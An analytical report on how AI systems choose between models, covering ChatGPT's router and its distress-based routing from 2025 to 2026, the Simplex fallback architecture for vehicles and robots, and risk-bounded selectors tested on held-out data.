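Developers choose whether to install commercial routers like those in the tests above. In August 2025, OpenAI made a router the default for everyone logged in to ChatGPT, which had more than 700 million weekly users by the next month, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). Over the following 13 months, the company gave the router a safety role and ended its ordinary role, first for free users and then for most paying users. Nearly everything known about how the router worked comes from OpenAI, whose announcements do not give the share of messages it sent to the wrong model.

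### What the router chose between

GPT-5, released on August 7, 2025, was a group of models under one name. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, a technical description of the release, lists a fast model that answers most questions and a slower reasoning model for harder ones. A router chose between them based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools, and any explicit request, such as "think hard about this". When a user reached a usage limit, smaller versions of the two models took over. Paying users could also select the reasoning model themselves.

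OpenAI trained the router continuously on signals that included when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and measured correctness. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* points out that OpenAI did not disclose the router's architecture or training data. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much each signal counted.

Each signal could miss some bad choices. Users switch models when they notice a poor answer, but they may not notice a wrong answer that is fluent. They may also prefer an answer because it is quick or agreeable. Correctness is much harder to measure in advice to someone who is distressed than in arithmetic.

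### The launch-day outage

Users soon complained that GPT-5 was worse than the models it replaced, and posted examples of simple mistakes in mathematics and geography. The day after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the "autoswitcher" had been out of action for "a chunk of the day" and that GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" as a result (quoted in Willison, 2025). On Reddit, he called the failure a "sev", which TechRadar's *'We hear you'* explains as a system issue. According to Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy*, some questions did not reach the reasoning model when they should have.

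If the fast model answers everything while the selector is down, the system performs exactly as well as the fast model alone. It loses the gains from selection but can't do worse than its default, as it could if a working selector switched models when it shouldn't.

Router outages and routing mistakes also need different checks. An outage suddenly lowers the share of messages reaching the reasoning model, which an operator can detect without grading any answers. A working router can misroute many messages while that share stays normal, and the operator can find these mistakes only by comparing both models' answers.

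In his post, Altman reported the outage and promised changes to the "decision boundary" so that users would get the right model more often, which implies that the router had also made poor choices while it was working. The decision boundary is how strongly a question must seem to need reasoning before the router switches to the reasoning model. Lowering it sends more hard questions to that model, but also more easy ones, which then take longer and cost more. Altman did not say whether OpenAI would raise or lower it.

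OpenAI is the only source for the claim that the outage made GPT-5 seem worse. The complaints fit that explanation, but they would also fit a simpler one in which the fast model was not much better than its predecessor. Axios suggests this as another likely reason for the poor reception.

### Telling users which model answered

Many users had assumed that GPT-5 was a single model. Goldman (2025) reports in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* that they resented the lack of control, and that some suspected OpenAI of deliberately misleading them. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist who studies routing, told Goldman that the router might be sending parts of one question to different models, which could make an answer contradict itself, but could not confirm this because users and researchers could not see the router's decisions.

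Altman promised to make it clearer which model was answering and easier to turn on reasoning manually. On August 12, OpenAI added a choice between Auto, Fast and Thinking, and restored the older GPT-4o model to the menu for all paying users. It still expected most people to want Auto. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* objects that this only shifted the problem to users, who now had to make up for the router's failures themselves.

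### Routing conversations that show distress

OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2, 2025) announced that the router would soon start sending some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model. OpenAI explained that reasoning models spend longer working through the context, and that in its tests they followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate.

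The switch would happen regardless of which model the user had selected. Previously, the router had chosen a model only when users left the choice to it, but now it could also override their selection.

Testing began later that month. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, described the test in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on September 28. The system chose a model for each message and could switch temporarily to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for such conversations. ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked. A label on every answer would also inform users who don't suspect a switch.

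Turley was responding to GPT-4o users, whom Beebom's *ChatGPT Gets Parental Controls as GPT-4o Users Push Back* describes as furious about the automatic switching. Goldman had reported in August that some users treated older models as therapists, friends or romantic partners. For them, a switch could replace a familiar model in the middle of a painful conversation. Turley's description was also broader than the original plan, covering "sensitive and emotional topics", which come up in many conversations where nobody is in acute distress.

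On October 3, OpenAI began sending these conversations to an updated version of GPT-5 Instant, its fast model, instead of the reasoning model if the user had selected Auto or a model without reasoning. It said that GPT-5 Instant now handled them as well as the reasoning model did and answered sooner. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) confirms this, but neither it nor the October 3 announcement includes the test results behind the policy. A month before the change, the company had presented longer reasoning as an advantage for people in distress. New training may have closed the gap between the two models, but the evidence for this is OpenAI's own assurance.

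If the assurance is correct, the change made the system depend less on the router. Most messages sent in Auto went to the fast model, so a person in crisis would usually reach a model trained to respond even if the router missed the crisis. The router would matter most for people who had selected an older model such as GPT-4o.

### Missed crises and needless switches

A distress router can miss a crisis and leave the person with a model that responds badly, or it can switch needlessly and interrupt, for example, someone writing a sad short story. Making the router more sensitive reduces missed crises but increases needless switches.

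Suppose that one message in 1,000 comes from someone in acute distress, and that the router catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. In a million messages, it catches 900 from people in distress and misses 100. It also makes 9,990 needless switches, about 11 for every correct one. By the break-even rule, the router is worth using if a correct switch does more than about 11 times as much good, on average, as a needless one does harm.

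That seems plausible if a correct switch can help prevent a suicide and a needless one only makes a reply sound unfamiliar. But needless switches could also teach people to hide their distress, which would make later crises harder to detect. And a correct switch helps only if the second model responds better.

OpenAI's announcements do not give the rates of either error, but the company has been more explicit about some related decisions. When it is unsure whether a user is an adult, it applies the under-18 version of ChatGPT, and adults can correct the mistake by verifying their age. Since May 2026, users have also been able to name a trusted contact whom ChatGPT may alert if they seem to be at risk of suicide. Both automated systems and trained reviewers assess the risk before an alert goes out. The extra check makes sense because a needless alert to a relative is more harmful than a needless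 change of model.

### Risk that builds over a conversation

A single message may not contain enough information for either decision. Someone might write that they see no reason to go on, talk about other things for an hour, and then ask how to find a new home for their dog. Someone moving abroad might ask exactly the same question. A router that reads only the last message has to treat the two people alike, as the dropout selectors did with students whose records looked identical, although here the missing information is earlier in the conversation.

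The router chose a model for each message, but it may have read earlier messages to do so. OpenAI said the router used the context of the conversation, but did not say how far back it looked.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 14, 2026) acknowledges that a request can seem ordinary by itself but mean something very different after earlier signs of distress or harmful intent. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to connect such signs within a conversation. It also introduced "safety summaries," short factual notes that a separate model writes to carry information from one conversation to another. OpenAI keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

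OpenAI tested the changes on simulated high-risk conversations that it had designed to be difficult, and measured how often the model gave the intended safe response.

| Test | Improvement for suicide and self-harm | Improvement for harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations, with GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

These figures are hard to interpret without the starting points. If the 50% is a relative improvement, safe responses might have risen from 20% to 30% of cases, leaving 70% unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, leaving 10%. The conversations were also simulated and deliberately difficult, so we can't use the results to estimate how often ChatGPT misses a crisis in ordinary use.

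The company also rated the summaries in more than 4,000 evaluations, where they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because a mistake in a summary could make ChatGPT too cautious, or not cautious enough, in a later conversation. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between responses written with and without the summaries. This is some evidence that ChatGPT doesn't often overreact to them, but an average over ordinary chats could hide rare bad cases.

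These results are all internal, and they concern how a model responds to a message, not whether a router picks the right model. Training the default model to recognise danger reduces the need for a router to detect it first and switch models.

### The December 2025 rollback

On December 11, 2025, before that update, OpenAI removed automatic switching to a reasoning model for free users and subscribers to Go, its cheapest plan. These users then got GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected Thinking from a menu. WIRED first reported the change, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* relays its findings.

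The router had increased the use of reasoning models. Shortly after the launch, Altman said it had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among subscribers to Plus, the standard paid plan. These company figures measure use, not how many of the extra answers were better than the fast model's would have been. But they suggest that few free users would turn on reasoning themselves, so the rollback probably left some hard questions with the fast model.

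Sources give different reasons for the change. OpenAI described it in the release note as a way "to maximize choice" and told WIRED that free and Go users preferred the standard chat. One unnamed source familiar with the matter told WIRED that the router had reduced the number of daily users, because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. The Decoder adds that reasoning models cost more to run, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* treats saving money as the main reason.

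The explanation about waiting times is consistent with a router that chose well by the criteria it was built to use. If those criteria gave too little weight to waiting time, the router could improve the answers and still lose users.

The rollback also stopped ChatGPT from forwarding distressed messages to specialised models, according to The Decoder. OpenAI justified this by saying that GPT-5.2 Instant scored better on safety benchmarks. The practical loss may have been small, because the October policy already sent such conversations to the fast model when users had selected Auto.

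### ChatGPT in late 2026

Paying users kept automatic switching for longer, but it became less prominent. In March 2026 OpenAI moved Auto from the main menu to a setting, and on September 14 it retired automatic switching to reasoning for Plus and for Pro, the most expensive personal plan. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* describes the arrangement at the end of October:

| Plan | How a message gets extra reasoning |
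|---|---|
| Free and Go | The user selects Think |
| Plus and Pro | The user selects a thinking level |
| Business | The user selects a thinking level, or leaves on a setting that adds thinking automatically |

GPT-6 reached paying users in October, and one of its models, GPT-6 Sol, handles every thinking level except the highest, Pro. Most paying users therefore adjust how long one model thinks, whereas the router used to choose between two models. This is close to the single model OpenAI had planned since the GPT-5 launch, except that the user now decides how long it thinks. For free and Go accounts, OpenAI's release notes list GPT-6 Luna as the model, but its help page lists the older GPT-5.6 Luna.

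Some automatic choices remain. When subscribers to the $200 Pro plan use up their weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro, ChatGPT moves them to an older model. A feature called Fast answers, introduced in April 2026, gives quick replies to common factual questions when ChatGPT has a high-confidence answer ready. These replies do not use past chats, and users can turn the feature off.

After the September change, ChatGPT also "can still switch automatically for safety purposes", according to the release note for Plus and Pro. The note does not specify what triggers a switch, which model ChatGPT switches to, or whether it notifies the user.

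## A simple fallback with a separate monitor

ChatGPT's safety routing depends on judging from a conversation whether someone is in danger. In a car or an aircraft, engineers can sometimes calculate instead whether a simple backup could still prevent an accident. The computer scientist Lui Sha described a design that relies on this calculation, the Simplex architecture, in a 2001 article called *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. It has three parts:

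- a capable controller that nobody has been able to verify, such as a neural network that steers a car
- a simple controller that engineers have verified, meaning that they have proved that it works under stated conditions
- a monitor that hands control to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the system safe

### The switching condition

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with two sorting programs, a slow, verified one and a fast, unverified one. The fast program may rearrange a list but not add, delete or change items. A separate program then checks whether the list is in order, which is easier than sorting it. If the fast program gets the order wrong or takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final result is always correct.

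A steering or braking command is harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether it is the right one. Simplex therefore checks only where the command would lead. A state, such as a car's position and speed, is recoverable if the simple controller could take over there and keep the system safe. The rule is:

allow the capable controller's command only if it leads to a recoverable state

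If it doesn't, the simple controller takes over at once, while the system is still recoverable. Sha's example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight-control software is complex, but its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

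Unlike a Simplex monitor, a learned selector picks the member that is likely to be more accurate. Suppose a network's plan has a 99% chance of being better than braking, but following it would bring the car so close to an obstacle that braking could no longer prevent a collision. A selector based only on accuracy picks the network, while a Simplex monitor brakes. On an empty road, the monitor leaves the network in control even when the simple controller would drive slightly better. Simplex is therefore not designed to close the oracle gap.

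*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the simple controller doesn't have to do the same job as the capable one. A controller that can only bring a car to a safe stop may be enough.

Engineers can also combine the two designs by treating a learned selector and all its members as the capable controller. The monitor then checks the final command, whichever member produced it. If the selector picks the wrong member, the drive can still be slower or less comfortable, but the car will stay in the recoverable states as long as the monitor's sensors and calculations are right.

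Aviation has a standard for this kind of design, called run-time assurance. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) sets requirements for the safety monitor, the switch and the recovery function, and its examples include a machine-learning autopilot. ASTM wrote it mainly for drones, though it may also apply to parts of crewed aircraft. Designers can follow it to use functions that can't pass conventional certification, but the parts that guard against their failures must still meet the assurance level set by a safety assessment. ASTM lists the 2021 edition as active.

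### Stopping distance and delay

For a car whose fallback is to brake, the main question is whether it has enough room to stop:

distance needed = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking)

At 20 m/s (45 mph) with braking of 6 m/s², a car needs about 33 m to stop. If the monitor takes half a second to detect the danger and apply the brakes, the car travels another 10 m before it starts to slow.

| Speed | Braking | Distance while braking | Distance during a 0.5 s delay | Total |
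|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 6 m/s² | 8.3 m | 5 m | 13.3 m |
| 20 m/s | 6 m/s² | 33.3 m | 10 m | 43.3 m |
| 20 m/s | 3 m/s² | 66.7 m | 10 m | 76.7 m |
| 30 m/s | 6 m/s² | 75 m | 15 m | 90 m |

Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s is 40 m from a stationary obstacle. If it brakes immediately, it stops with almost 7 m to spare. If it brakes half a second later, it hits the obstacle at about 6 m/s (14 mph). A test that scores only which option a selector picks would count both decisions as equally correct, even though the second comes too late to avoid the collision.

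The monitor therefore has to look far enough ahead to allow for delays and errors in its model of the vehicle. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) measured how far ahead the monitor had to look for a small wheeled robot that had to stay within 1 m of its path. They injected steering faults into the main controller. The monitor predicted where each command would take the robot, and switched to a verified path-following controller if the robot could not recover from the predicted state.

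In a simulation that used the same equations as the safety calculation, looking 0.05 seconds ahead was enough. On the real robot, it was not:

| How far ahead the monitor looked | Switches to a fallback | Times the robot strayed more than 1 m | Largest distance from the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 s | 129 | 3 | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.68 m |

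These totals combine three fallback arrangements and three path curvatures. The safety calculation left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays, so its proof did not fully apply to the real robot. Looking further ahead made up for this, but the researchers found the right distance through testing rather than proof.

### When switching causes instability

Switching between two controllers can be dangerous even if each works well alone. For example, a system might have two errors, a and b, that should both be zero. At each step, controller 1 changes the pair (a, b) to (2b, 0), and controller 2 changes it to (0, 2a). Either controller removes both errors if it acts twice in a row. Starting from (0, 1), controller 1 gives (2, 0) and then (0, 0).

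If the two controllers alternate, the errors instead go from (0, 1) to (2, 0), (0, 4), (8, 0) and (0, 16). The error doubles at every step because each controller turns the error the other leaves into a larger one. After ten steps, the error is 1,024.

A minimum dwell time, which requires each controller to stay in charge for a certain period, prevents this. In the example, two steps are enough. *Adaptive Control* (2024) cites a general result by Geromel and Colaneri for linear systems, in which the next state is a fixed weighted sum of the current values. They showed that if every controller is stable by itself, there is always a minimum dwell time that keeps the switched system stable.

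According to *Stabilizing switching signals* (2017), slow switching is not enough if some of the controllers are unstable, because the system must also avoid spending too long under them. A learned controller often comes with no proof of stability, so a minimum dwell time alone does not guarantee that a system using one will be stable. A designer also cannot safely treat the minimum as an average and allow some faster switches. Della Rossa and Tanwani (2024), in *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, give a counterexample in which a dwell time guarantees stability when it is the minimum time between switches, but not when it is only the average.

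A dwell time can also delay an urgent switch. A car moving at 20 m/s travels 20 m if it has to wait one second before braking, and the software in Uber's car in Tempe similarly suppressed braking for one second. It is safer to allow the switch to the fallback at any time and restrict only the switch back.

Jäger and colleagues restrict the switch back with hysteresis, setting different thresholds for switching in each direction. Their robot returns to the main controller only when it is well inside a small region around the path, where the fallback is certain to keep reducing the error.

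Their tests also suggest that switching between fallbacks during a recovery is risky. The robot had a slow fallback and a fast one. With the monitor's look-ahead set to 0.5 seconds, the robot strayed more than 1 m in three of 43 recoveries when it could switch between the two, and in none of 86 when it had only one. The researchers traced the three failures to direct switches to the fast fallback during a recovery.

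### Controller switching in ROSE-Drive

*ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) describes a simulated driving system that switches between simple and learned components at several levels. A learned driving model proposes a path, while hand-written routines handle manoeuvres such as merging and passing obstacles. One of two controllers then turns the chosen path into steering, throttle and brake commands. The default is a feedback controller, whose corrections depend on the current error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. The alternative is a small neural network.

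The system measures how badly the car is following its path by dividing each of three errors by a limit and taking the largest result. The limits are 0.5 m for sideways position, 15° for direction and 2.5 m/s for speed. A car that is 0.6 m off its path, 6° off in direction and 1 m/s too slow scores 1.2, 0.4 and 0.4, so its overall error is 1.2. The switching rules are:

- If the error stays above 1 for 0.3 seconds, the learned controller takes over.
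- If it stays below 0.5 for 0.5 seconds, the feedback controller returns.
- The learned controller can stay in charge for at most 3 seconds at a time.
- A 1-second cooldown limits how soon it can take over again.

The 0.3-second wait stops a brief spike in the error from causing a switch, though a car at 20 m/s travels 6 m in that time. The gap between the thresholds of 1 and 0.5 is another form of hysteresis. If the error never falls, the time limit and the cooldown together limit the learned controller to about three-quarters of the time. The learned controller also takes over if the car alternates between strong acceleration and braking four times within 2 seconds. The paper presents these limits as a way to prevent repeated switching, but does not prove that they keep the car stable.

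This arrangement reverses Simplex, because the simple controller drives by default and the learned one takes over when the simple one performs poorly. The trigger also measures how well the car follows its path rather than whether the car could still stop, and a car can accurately follow a path that leads into an obstacle.

A final safety filter is closer to a Simplex monitor. It checks each command for traffic-rule violations and possible contact with tracked objects or lidar-detected surfaces, and it can brake or limit the car's speed regardless of which component is in charge. A separate check decides whether the car can keep following an earlier path without a new one from the driving model. The car can do so only if the path and the clear road ahead are each at least as long as the calculated stopping distance plus a safety margin.

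After a merge, ROSE-Drive returns control to the driving model only after checking the gaps to nearby vehicles and whether the car could brake, hold its speed or accelerate over the next 2 seconds without a conflict. The model then drives for a trial period of up to 2 seconds, during which the merging routine can take control back. In one merge, the car was travelling at 10.9 m/s, above the model's limit of 9.7 m/s, and the model commanded full braking in moving traffic. The merging routine kept control for another 0.4 seconds until the checks passed.

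### What the ablations tested

Huang and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the system and tested each version once on 62 simulated routes. They report collisions with other vehicles for only some versions.

| Version | Average driving score | Successful routes | Vehicle collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 99.77 | 60 | 0 |
| Driving model alone | 83.72 | 39 | – |
| Driving model with extra perception and the safety filter | 86.97 | 41 | 17 |
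| Routines control the whole car when active | 84.47 | 41 | – |
| Immediate return to the driving model, without checks or a trial | 95.20 | 55 | 4 |
| Driving model also handles cruising and following | 95.68 | 55 | 5 |
| Updates on a fixed schedule | 94.75 | 53 | – |
| Decision trees choose the tasks | 92.11 | 50 | – |
| Rule-based planner replaces the driving model | 71.83 | 27 | – |

Removing the checks and the trial period reduced the number of successful routes by five and led to four collisions, which supports treating the switch back as a hazard. The 95% interval for the resulting loss in driving score is 1.4 to 8.5 points. Adding only the extra perception and the safety filter to the driving model added just two successful routes and left 17 collisions, so a final check on commands was no substitute for the routines that planned the manoeuvres.

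None of the versions changed the rules for switching between the feedback and learned controllers, so the results don't show whether the 0.3-second trigger, the 3-second limit or the 1-second cooldown helps. They also don't isolate the effect of the safety filter, because no version removed only that filter from the full system.

The choice of routes also favoured the full system, because the researchers chose 18 of the 62 from those where the driving model did badly. On 138 routes not used in development, from the same benchmark, the success rate was 93.5% with or without ROSE-Drive. On 160 routes not used in development, from a newer version of the benchmark, it was 73.1% without ROSE-Drive and 95.0% with it.

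### Shared blind spots

A monitor can't protect a car from an object that the monitor fails to detect. In these tests, ROSE-Drive's safety filter relies partly on the same perception network as the driving model, so both could miss the same pedestrian, although the filter could still detect the pedestrian with lidar. The paper does not report whether a shared miss caused any of the 17 collisions. Digital controls in nuclear plants have a similar problem. *GURU* (2026) reports that the main concern about simultaneous failures in these controls is software faults that affect every identical copy, and that the established defence is to use different designs.

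*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), which Sha co-wrote, describes a monitor with its own obstacle detector. The detector applies fixed geometric rules to lidar measurements and is guaranteed to detect any obstacle above a minimum height, and this minimum height increases with distance. The guarantee limits the car's speed. In the earlier example, a car travelling at 20 m/s would need a detector guaranteed to work at 43 m.

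They tested the monitor in a simulator by making the driving network miss a stationary obstacle in the car's lane. The car crashed in all ten runs without the monitor and in none with it.

Safety standards normally forbid a monitor from using unverified information, but Bansal and colleagues prove that it can sometimes do so without weakening the guarantee. Their monitor uses the driving network's lane detection to tell whether an obstacle is in the car's way. This is allowed because lane detection and obstacle detection don't depend on each other's results. The monitor can't use an earlier processing step that feeds the network's obstacle detector, because an error there could make both miss the same obstacle.

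However, the guarantee covers only cases where obstacle detection fails and lane detection works. In the test, one network did both using the same cameras and lidar, so a single cause could make both fail. The proof also assumes working sensors and stationary obstacles, so it would not have covered the woman crossing the road in Tempe.

### Unsafe fallbacks

Even a verified fallback can be dangerous in the wrong situation. Hard braking can cause a crash if a lorry is close behind, and a stopped car is in danger on a railway crossing. In Simplex terms, such states are not recoverable by braking, so the monitor has to act before the car reaches them. The architecture offers no guarantee if the car is already in such a state.

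Jäger and colleagues addressed this by giving the robot more than one fallback and calculating in advance where each one works. They divided the possible combinations of sideways and directional error into small cells. For each cell and each range of path curvature, they calculated every route the robot might take over the next 3.5 seconds, allowing for uncertainty. They kept the cell only if all those routes stayed within 1 m of the path and ended in the small region around it. The calculations took about 100 minutes for each fallback, but the monitor then only has to look up which cells are safe for the curves ahead. On the robot, each decision took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.1 milliseconds at worst, well within the 50 milliseconds between commands.

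The monitor can switch too late if the assumptions behind its calculation are wrong. If a wet road halves a car's braking from 6 to 3 m/s², a monitor that still uses 6 will switch about 33 m too late at 20 m/s. Engineers also have to design the switching rule separately for each system, as *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes. For a task such as giving medical advice, designers may be unable to calculate which states are recoverable and may have to rely on statistical limits on error instead.

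### The cost of caution

A monitor that switches too readily can make a system almost useless. In another test by Bansal and colleagues, the undetected obstacle stood in the next lane, where it posed no danger. The car finished all ten runs without a monitor, but only one with a monitor that ignored lanes, because it kept making emergency stops. When the monitor used lane information and only released the throttle for obstacles in the next lane, the car finished seven runs. The car never hit the obstacle in any version.

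Another way to reduce unnecessary stops is to let the capable controller try again. The monitor sends the planner the obstacle's location instead of braking at once, and accepts a new plan if it passes the safety check. In a separate simulation with an obstacle in the car's own lane, this let the car finish 29 of 39 runs. It works only if the planner finds a new path before the car has to brake.

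Having two fallbacks also gave Jäger and colleagues' main controller slightly more freedom. In 1,000 simulated runs of each arrangement, the robot's average distance from its path when the monitor stepped in was 0.44 m with both fallbacks, 0.41 m with only the slow one and 0.39 m with only the fast one. This small gain has to be weighed against the three failures on the real robot.

Next, a neural network that imitates a human operator drove the robot along an urban track three times, with the monitor looking 0.6 seconds ahead. Apart from switches at the start and end of the track, the monitor stepped in about once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds, and the robot stayed within 0.42 m of its path. The monitor interfered very little with a network that was driving well, but three runs without deliberate faults are a weak test of whether it would catch a serious mistake.

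## Selectors with error bounds and the option to abstain

When engineers cannot calculate which states a verified fallback can recover from, they can use held-out data to limit how often a selector makes a bad choice. The limit applies to the share of bad choices over many cases, so it cannot rule out a bad choice in the next case.

*Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Uddin, Khider and Bauer, 2026) describes a selector of this kind. It chooses between an accurate but complex reference model and a simpler model that needs less computation and is easier to inspect. The selector uses only the input, so it can choose without running either model.

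### Setting the threshold on held-out data

The method depends on how much worse the simple model is on each case:

extra error = error of the simple model − error of the reference model

The designer chooses a tolerance, such as 1 m, and counts a case as a violation if the extra error exceeds it. The designer also chooses a maximum violation rate, such as 20%. The procedure is then:

1. Run both models on cases with known answers and mark the violations.
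2. Use some of these cases to train the selector, which gives a higher score to inputs where the simple model seems likely to stay within the tolerance.
3. Score a separate set of held-out cases.
4. For each possible threshold, count the held-out cases that score above it and the violations among them, and calculate an upper confidence limit on the violation rate.
5. Choose the lowest threshold whose upper limit is within the maximum. In use, cases that score above it go to the simple model and the rest go to the reference model. If no threshold passes, every case goes to the reference model.

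The upper limit is easiest to calculate when there are no violations. If the true violation rate is p, the chance of seeing none in 300 independent cases is (1 − p)^300. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 0.0099

Zero violations in 300 cases therefore give a 95% upper limit of about 1% on the violation rate. At 90% confidence, the level Uddin and colleagues use, the limit is 0.76%. At that same level, five violations would raise it to 3.1%, and 20 would raise it to 8.9%. These limits hold only if the selector would send all 300 cases to the simple model and the cases are independent, which 300 consecutive moments from one drive are not.

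With a maximum violation rate of 20% and 90% confidence, the method is meant to have at most a 10% chance of choosing a threshold whose true violation rate is above 20%. That rate is an average over the cases sent to the simple model, so some of them can be much riskier than others. The guarantee is distribution-free, meaning it holds however the errors are distributed. It also holds when the selector is poor, but a poor selector sends fewer cases to the simple model.

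A selector that chooses five times a second makes 18,000 choices an hour, so even a 1% violation rate allows 180 violations an hour. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, a designer would need about 3 million independent cases without a violation.

### An error in the threshold search

The confidence limit is valid for one threshold chosen in advance, but the procedure tests many. Each test has up to a 10% chance of passing a threshold that it should reject. If ten such thresholds were tested independently, the chance that at least one passes could reach 65%. The tests here share most of their cases, so the chance is smaller, but it can still exceed 10%.

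Uddin and colleagues argue that no correction is necessary because they test the thresholds in a fixed order. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, prove that a fixed order is enough only if testing stops at the first threshold that fails. Uddin and colleagues start with the loosest threshold and continue past failures until one passes, so their proof doesn't hold. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) uses the same kind of test to decide when a language model can stop reasoning, but it stops testing at the first failure.

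A designer can fix this by starting with a strict threshold and loosening it for as long as the tests pass. Even with no violations, the strict threshold must let through at least 11 held-out cases to pass a test for a maximum violation rate of 20% at 90% confidence, and at least 45 for a maximum of 5%. The designer could instead test ten thresholds at 99% confidence each, which keeps the total risk of a wrong pass below 10%.

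### Coverage and violations

The main tests used 35 datasets, each recording a neural network's accuracy under 2,000 combinations of training settings. The models predicted this accuracy from the settings. The reference model averaged 1,500 decision trees, and the simple model was a single tree. For each dataset, about 300 cases were used to set the threshold. The table gives the results for a maximum violation rate of 20%.

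| Tolerance | Cases within the tolerance | Cases sent to the simple model | Violation rate among cases sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 66% | 24% | 15% |
| 1 | 74% | 45% | 14% |
| 2 | 82% | 66% | 12% |

The published figures imply that the 66% average includes seven of the 35 datasets where the method found no acceptable threshold and sent no cases to the simple model, and that it sent about 83% of cases to that model on the other 28.

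The selectors were weak: given one case within the tolerance and one violation, the typical selector scored the case within the tolerance higher only 59% of the time, where chance would give 50%. With a tolerance of 2, using the simple model on every case would have produced an average violation rate of 18%, which is below the maximum. The high coverage was therefore due more to the simple model being accurate enough than to skilful selection. The test on held-out data was still useful because it prevented the simple model from being used on datasets where it seemed too inaccurate.

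Uddin and colleagues also counted how often the violation rate on new test cases exceeded the maximum. They compared their method with a selector that used the simple model whenever its score was at least 0.5.

| Maximum violation rate | Exceeded with the tested threshold | Exceeded with the fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 of 34 (21%) | 151 of 172 (88%) |
| 20% | 8 of 66 (12%) | 128 of 172 (74%) |
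| 30% | 6 of 82 (7%) | 106 of 172 (62%) |

When the maximum was set at 5%, the method exceeded it 36% of the time. Uddin and colleagues attribute the high rates at strict maximums to small samples and borderline cases. But an exact confidence limit already accounts for small samples, so the faulty search may have contributed. The method could also have exceeded the maximum by chance in some cases, since the test sets had only about 300 cases each.

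The counts also exclude every attempt in which the method sent nothing to the simple model. The 7 failures are 3% of all 210 combinations of dataset and tolerance, which is within the promised 10%. But a designer deploys only the selectors that pass, and the guarantee doesn't limit the failure rate among those. On 22 other datasets, covering subjects such as house prices, air quality and robotics, the method exceeded a 10% maximum in none of 35 cases and a 20% maximum in one of 38.

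### What the bound leaves out

The bound limits how often the extra error exceeds the tolerance, regardless of by how much. With a tolerance of 1 m, an extra error of 1.2 m counts the same as one of 40 m. A designer can add a separate limit for severe failures, but that limit must be much lower, so checking it takes more data. For example, showing that extra errors exceed 10 m in at most 0.1% of cases requires about 3,000 held-out cases with no error that large.

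A limit on the overall violation rate can hide a dangerous subgroup. If 300 cases produce no violations, the 95% upper limit on the violation rate is about 1%. But if only 15 of those cases were at night, the limit for night driving alone is 18%. Lowering it to 1% would take about 300 night cases without a violation.

Extra error is also a relative measure, so if both models overlook the same pedestrian, the simple model's extra error is zero and the case counts as safe. Some research excludes this problem by assumption. *Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), for instance, treats the model that receives the difficult cases as more powerful everywhere. Uddin and colleagues note that their method works with any yes-or-no definition of safety, so a designer could count collisions or large absolute errors instead of extra error.

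Controlling risk also does not make a selector better than the best predictor it chooses among. *Routeability Before Routing* (2026) tested language-model routers, including some that limited their risk or could abstain, on four benchmarks and could not establish an advantage over the best single model on any benchmark.

### Why the bound lapses under distribution shift

The guarantee assumes that future cases come from the same source as the held-out ones. Suppose 95% of the cases sent to the simple model are in dry weather, with a violation rate of 0.5%, and 5% are in rain, with a rate of 10%. The overall rate is just under 1%. In a wet month when 40% of these cases are in rain, the overall rate rises to 4.3%, even though the models and the selector haven't changed.

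If the designer knows the new mix, the calculation can count each rainy case eight times and each dry case about 0.63 times. But only about 15 of 300 held-out cases would be rainy, and they would get 40% of the weight in the estimate. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) warns that such large weights may require more held-out data, and that estimating the weights adds another source of error. *ReCIRC* (2026) instead estimates the risk for each kind of input. This approach remains valid when only the mix changes, to the extent that those estimates are accurate. Neither approach works if the violation rate in wet weather rises, for example because the rain turns to ice.

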